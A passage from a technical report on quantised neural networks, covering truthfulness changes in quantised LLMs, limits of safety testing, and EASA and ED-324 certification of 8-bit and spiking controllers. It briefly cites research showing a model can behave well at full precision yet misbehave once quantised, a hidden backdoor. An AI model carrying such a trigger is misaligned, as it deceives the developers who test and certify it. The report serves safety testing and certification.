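4-bit quantisation seems to reduce truthfulness only slightly. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, tested models on questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.1% of them truthfully at full precision, 59.6% after quantisation with AWQ and 59.2% after quantisation with GPTQ.

Each exception is again limited to one quantized version of a model. When Fu and colleagues asked whether two statements joined by "and" were true, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 91.8% at full precision and 93.4% with GPTQ, but only 73.7% with AWQ. Two 2-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, made with variants of the same method, scored 92.0% and 49.4% on statements containing "not", where guessing would give about 50%.

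### What a test of the shipped version establishes

Tests of this kind can show that a version has become less safe, but they can't rule out small changes. If a share $c$ of the verdicts differ between two versions and the test has $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error on the change in the harmful-reply rate is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}.$$

Kaya's first test had 562 prompts, and 18% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts changed, which gives a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 7,000 prompts. Even then, a developer who found no overall change could be missing up to 10,000 additional harmful replies per million similar requests.

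Unlike a proof, the margin applies only to requests like those in the test, not to those an attacker would search for. Reusing old attacks is a poor way to test for these. Bernhard and colleagues found that inputs designed to fool a full-precision image classifier often failed against its quantised version, and that inputs designed for the quantised version often failed against the original. A tester therefore has to search for new attacks on the shipped version, preferably with some methods that don't rely on gradients, because quantisation can make gradients useless.

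However, a test on the device includes the effects of things a proof usually leaves out, such as converter bugs and the camera's processing. Unlike the proofs about quantised classifiers, it needs no description of the device's arithmetic. The test needs to use the deployed device and software, because a result for the original model may not apply to the deployed copy. Kaya also cites research by Egashira and colleagues showing that a model that behaves well at full precision can misbehave once quantised.

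The exact version of a language model includes the weight file, the program that runs it, the instructions added to each prompt and the sampling settings. For a vision system, it also includes the camera software and the accelerator's driver. A phone update can replace the driver without changing the network, so the developer should repeat at least a short comparison after each update.

Kadadekar proposes a quick way to decide which versions need full safety tests, based on how much the wording of refusals has changed. The method flagged all ten versions that kept most of their quality but lost many refusals, and marked 23 of the 45 versions as low risk. But Kadadekar tuned it on the same 45 versions, so developers would need to recalibrate it before using it with other models or software.

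## What certification rules require of the deployed system

Aircraft makers have to satisfy a regulator before they deploy a quantised neural network, while phone makers can decide for themselves how much testing one needs. Regulators are still writing most of their rules on neural networks.

### The texts and their status in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and not yet definitive guidance. Developers can use it until formal rules exist, and EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects.

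In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more highly automated systems, and took comments until 12 August. In November 2025, it had proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

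The aviation industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE (2026), the European partner, calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment. The joint committee was formed in 2019 and released a draft for consultation in August 2025, when SAE International (2025), the American partner, was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. Publication has since slipped to the end of the year. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with another committee meeting scheduled for 7 December.

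ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, covers safety and AI in road vehicles. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes risk factors, methods and processes for industry in general, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. A follow-up series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in draft. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, points to the series' planned appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series applies to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise. Spiking networks therefore fall within its scope, but it is due to give specific details only for machine learning in general.

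EASA's second issue is detailed enough to work through for a particular network.

### Trained model and inference model

EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which runs on the target platform. The distinction goes back at least to EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021), a project with the company Daedalean. To produce the inference model, the developer converts the trained model to a new format, optimises it for the device, and implements it in software or hardware.

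| Stage | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Trained model | Accuracy on test data, stability under small input changes, robustness in adverse conditions |
| Conversion and optimisation | The effect of every transformation on the model's behaviour |
| Inference model | Accuracy, stability and robustness again, and that no transformation has harmed the properties that matter |
| Target platform | That the network meets its requirements on the target, and again when connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors |

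EASA allows the inference model's outputs to differ from the trained model's within tolerances that the developer sets. The developer then confirms that transforming the trained model into the inference model keeps the difference within those tolerances.

Suppose a controller's output must never exceed 0.5, and a verifier has proved that the trained model's output stays below 0.47 for every permitted input. If the developer sets a tolerance of 0.02, and the inference model's output never differs from the trained model's by more than that for any permitted input, then the inference model's output stays below 0.49 and meets the requirement. The margin rule for quantised networks uses the same reasoning.

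It is difficult to show that the difference stays within 0.02 everywhere. If the developer compares the two models on 10,000 independent test inputs and never finds a difference above 0.02, the 95% upper limit on the rate of larger differences is still about 0.03%. At 50 outputs a second, that limit would allow a larger difference about once a minute. A bound on the quantisation error, such as the one QEBVerif computes, would cover every input in the region, but it would show that the requirement is met only if it were 0.02 or less.

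EASA's guidance names quantisation as an optimisation that may affect a model's behaviour, so the developer must assess it as part of training and validation. The guidance also lists the choice of fixed-point arithmetic among the optimisations allowed later, during implementation, provided that they don't affect behaviour beyond the tolerances. The two passages are compatible if the size of the effect determines whether quantisation belongs to training or implementation. The developer could then treat quantisation as implementation for an 8-bit network with almost unchanged outputs, but would have to repeat the verification of the trained model for a 4-bit network that behaves differently.

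EASA's other example of an allowed optimisation is Winograd convolution. It invalidated more robustness proofs than any of the other four routines that Jia and Rinard tested. The rounding differences responsible were far smaller than any tolerance an engineer is likely to set, so a classifier's developer should apply the margin rule as well as a tolerance.

### How much a formal proof counts

EASA expects formal methods, or something similarly specific, to be necessary for showing that conversion and optimisation have preserved a model's properties. For robustness, it calls formal methods promising but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, such as proofs of local robustness. It also suggests using MILP to find attacks, which the developer can then add to the training data.

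A proof does not replace tests on the device. EASA describes tests against the requirements as necessary once the network is part of its final component, and these tests must include the target platform. The developer must also analyse differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification, such as different mathematical libraries. EASA does not require this analysis if the developer fully verifies the model's properties on the target itself. Running an enumeration on the chip, as suggested for spiking networks, would contribute to that verification, but running a solver on a workstation would not, even with a bit-exact model of the chip.

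EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined formal methods more closely in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which produced a report in April 2023. Their industrial example was a system that estimates how much longer a component will last. According to Collins Aerospace (2023), the project proposed formal methods for a set of key certification objectives, with EASA's validation. Collins was not a neutral judge, since it hoped the project would position it as a technology leader in the field, but EASA itself later described formal methods as an efficient means of meeting its objectives.

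Applications to real products are at an early stage. The concept paper includes partial trials of the guidance on Daedalean's visual landing system and Boeing's automatic taxiing system, but these are demonstrations, not approvals. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* describes recent certification projects in which EASA received a proposal to embed a deep neural network. A special condition is an extra requirement for a product with features that existing rules don't cover.

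### Accelerators and changes of chip

The hardware can be harder to approve than the network. EASA considers its existing hardware guidance sufficient for custom chips, reconfigurable chips and off-the-shelf architectures. It says that graphics processors and other AI accelerators need new guidance, because parts of these chips can interfere with each other in complex ways and their timing may not be deterministic.

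An 8-bit edge accelerator such as Google's Coral would probably fall into this gap. A developer can avoid it by running the 8-bit network on an ordinary processor or a reconfigurable chip, if either is fast enough.

EASA also sets out what a developer must repeat when moving an approved network to a new platform. The developer can reuse the evidence about training, but all the objectives on implementing and testing the inference model apply again. This makes sense if the new chip uses the same arithmetic. EASA's table also indicates that no change is expected to the assessment of optimisations, but if the network moves from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers, reusing the old assessment would miss the most important change. EASA's general rule on optimisations would require the developer to revisit that assessment whenever the new format affects behaviour.

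A developer can also buy a ready-made network together with the software that runs it, already verified on some platform. EASA then waives the tests of the trained model's accuracy, stability and robustness, but still requires them for the inference model. This is sensible because a developer who receives only an 8-bit file and a library from a supplier may not have access to the original floating-point network.

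### Exchange formats, generated code and qualified tools

To compare an inference model with a trained model, engineers need an exact description of what each computes. ONNX files don't provide one, for the reasons given in the discussion of rounding. *SONNX* (Jenn, 2026) presents the first results of the working group writing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems. The stricter version is meant to give each model an unambiguous meaning, whether a program interprets the file directly or translates it into lower-level code.

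Even a simple integer operation can give different results depending on how it is implemented. For example, a quantised layer may have to halve −7 and keep a whole number. Integer division in the programming language C gives −3 because it drops the fraction, while shifting the bits one place to the right gives −4 on most processors because it rounds down. Both results satisfy a specification that requires only division by two.

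Critical Software, a company in the working group, is writing formal definitions of the operations and of the graphs that connect them, so that a computer can check proofs about both. An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, covers a small, well-defined subset of operations. A library of verified operations would remove many of the conversion errors described in the previous section, but it would not prove that a network built from those operations is robust.

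The next step is to generate code from the exact description. A code generator for safety-related use can write plain C in which each block corresponds to one layer, every loop has a fixed length and the program reserves all its memory in advance. A reviewer can then trace each block back to the model and see the order of additions, as long as the compiler isn't allowed to reorder floating-point operations. EASA expects its existing aircraft software guidance to cover most of this work, with additions on topics such as memory management. Manino and colleagues' results suggest that verifying the generated code automatically will be harder than generating it.

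Converters, code generators and verifiers can contain bugs. In a paper for aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is reliable enough for its purpose, if someone independently checks all of its output. Otherwise, engineers who rely on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning is useful for tools that contain no AI.

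A second program could check a converter's output by comparing every weight and operation before and after conversion. A verifier's counterexamples are easy to check but its proofs are not, so an engineer who wants a proof to replace some tests would need to qualify the verifier. Alternatively, the verifier could output each proof as a series of steps that a much smaller program can check. Only the smaller program would then need qualification, although the written proof could be extremely long.

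### A spiking controller compared with an 8-bit one

EASA's objectives for training, implementing and testing a model don't mention spiking networks or analogue hardware. They don't rule out a digital spiking chip, but a developer would have to work out how to apply them to one.

Two hypothetical controllers for the same job must each produce an output between 0 and 1 every 20 milliseconds. One is an 8-bit network without loops. The other is a spiking network that runs for ten time steps per output and outputs the fraction of those steps at which its output neuron fired. Both developers need suitable data, accuracy tests, output tolerances, protection against hardware faults and tests on the target hardware. The spiking controller's developer needs more evidence on several points.

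With ten time steps, one extra spike changes the spiking controller's output by 0.1, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.02. The 8-bit controller's output moves in steps of 1/255, so it could be off by five steps and stay within the tolerance. With 100 time steps, the spiking controller could gain or lose two spikes, but it would have to run ten times as many steps in the same 20 milliseconds.

The developer also has to define the trained model much more precisely. An 8-bit network needs a rule for rounding and clamping. A spiking network also needs the reset rule, the formula for the leak and the order in which the chip adds inputs, applies the leak and checks the threshold. These details differed between snnTorch and Loihi 2, and Pedersen and colleagues' recurrent network lost about half its accuracy on Loihi 2. The safest approach is probably to finish training and validation in a bit-exact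 emulator of the chip, so that the trained and inference models compute the same function and the tolerance can be zero.

The spiking controller can also carry state from one reading to the next. The 8-bit controller always gives the same output for the same sensor reading, but the spiking controller does so only if it resets all its potentials before each reading. Without a reset, the developer has to test sequences of readings, and a proof has to cover every set of potentials that the network could reach. An 8-bit network with loops would have the same problem.

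EASA lists worst-case running time among the implementation requirements. This is easier to establish for the 8-bit network because it normally performs the same operations on every input. On an event-driven chip, the work depends on the number of spikes. If a network has 1,000 neurons with 100 outgoing connections each, and 2% of them fire at each step, ten steps require 20,000 updates. If every neuron fires at every step, they require a million. The developer must either show that the chip can process a million updates within 20 milliseconds without losing spikes, or prove a lower maximum for the number of updates.

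Some neuromorphic chips, such as Loihi and ODIN, can learn while they run. At this stage, EASA will not accept applications that learn in operation, so the developer of a controller on one of these chips would have to show that learning is off and that no fault or software error can switch it on. A developer using an accelerator that only runs trained networks would not have to show this, because the accelerator has no learning function.

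A spiking network on an asynchronous chip such as Speck or SpiNNaker2 may well be non-deterministic, in which case the developer would have to fit the variation between runs into the tolerance. A finished 8-bit network on a deterministic chip does not vary between runs, although EUROCAE describes AI systems in general as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

Aviation authorities approve a design, and the manufacturer then shows that each unit conforms to it. This is a problem for analogue chips because device mismatch makes outputs differ between copies of the same design, whereas two copies of an 8-bit controller can give identical outputs. The developer of an analogue chip would probably have to seek approval for the calibration procedure, with limits that every finished chip must meet and a schedule for repeating the measurements as the chip ages.

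A developer could avoid many of these hardware questions by running the spiking network on an ordinary processor or a reconfigurable chip, where EASA's existing guidance applies. But this would give up much of the energy saving that is usually the reason for choosing a neuromorphic chip.
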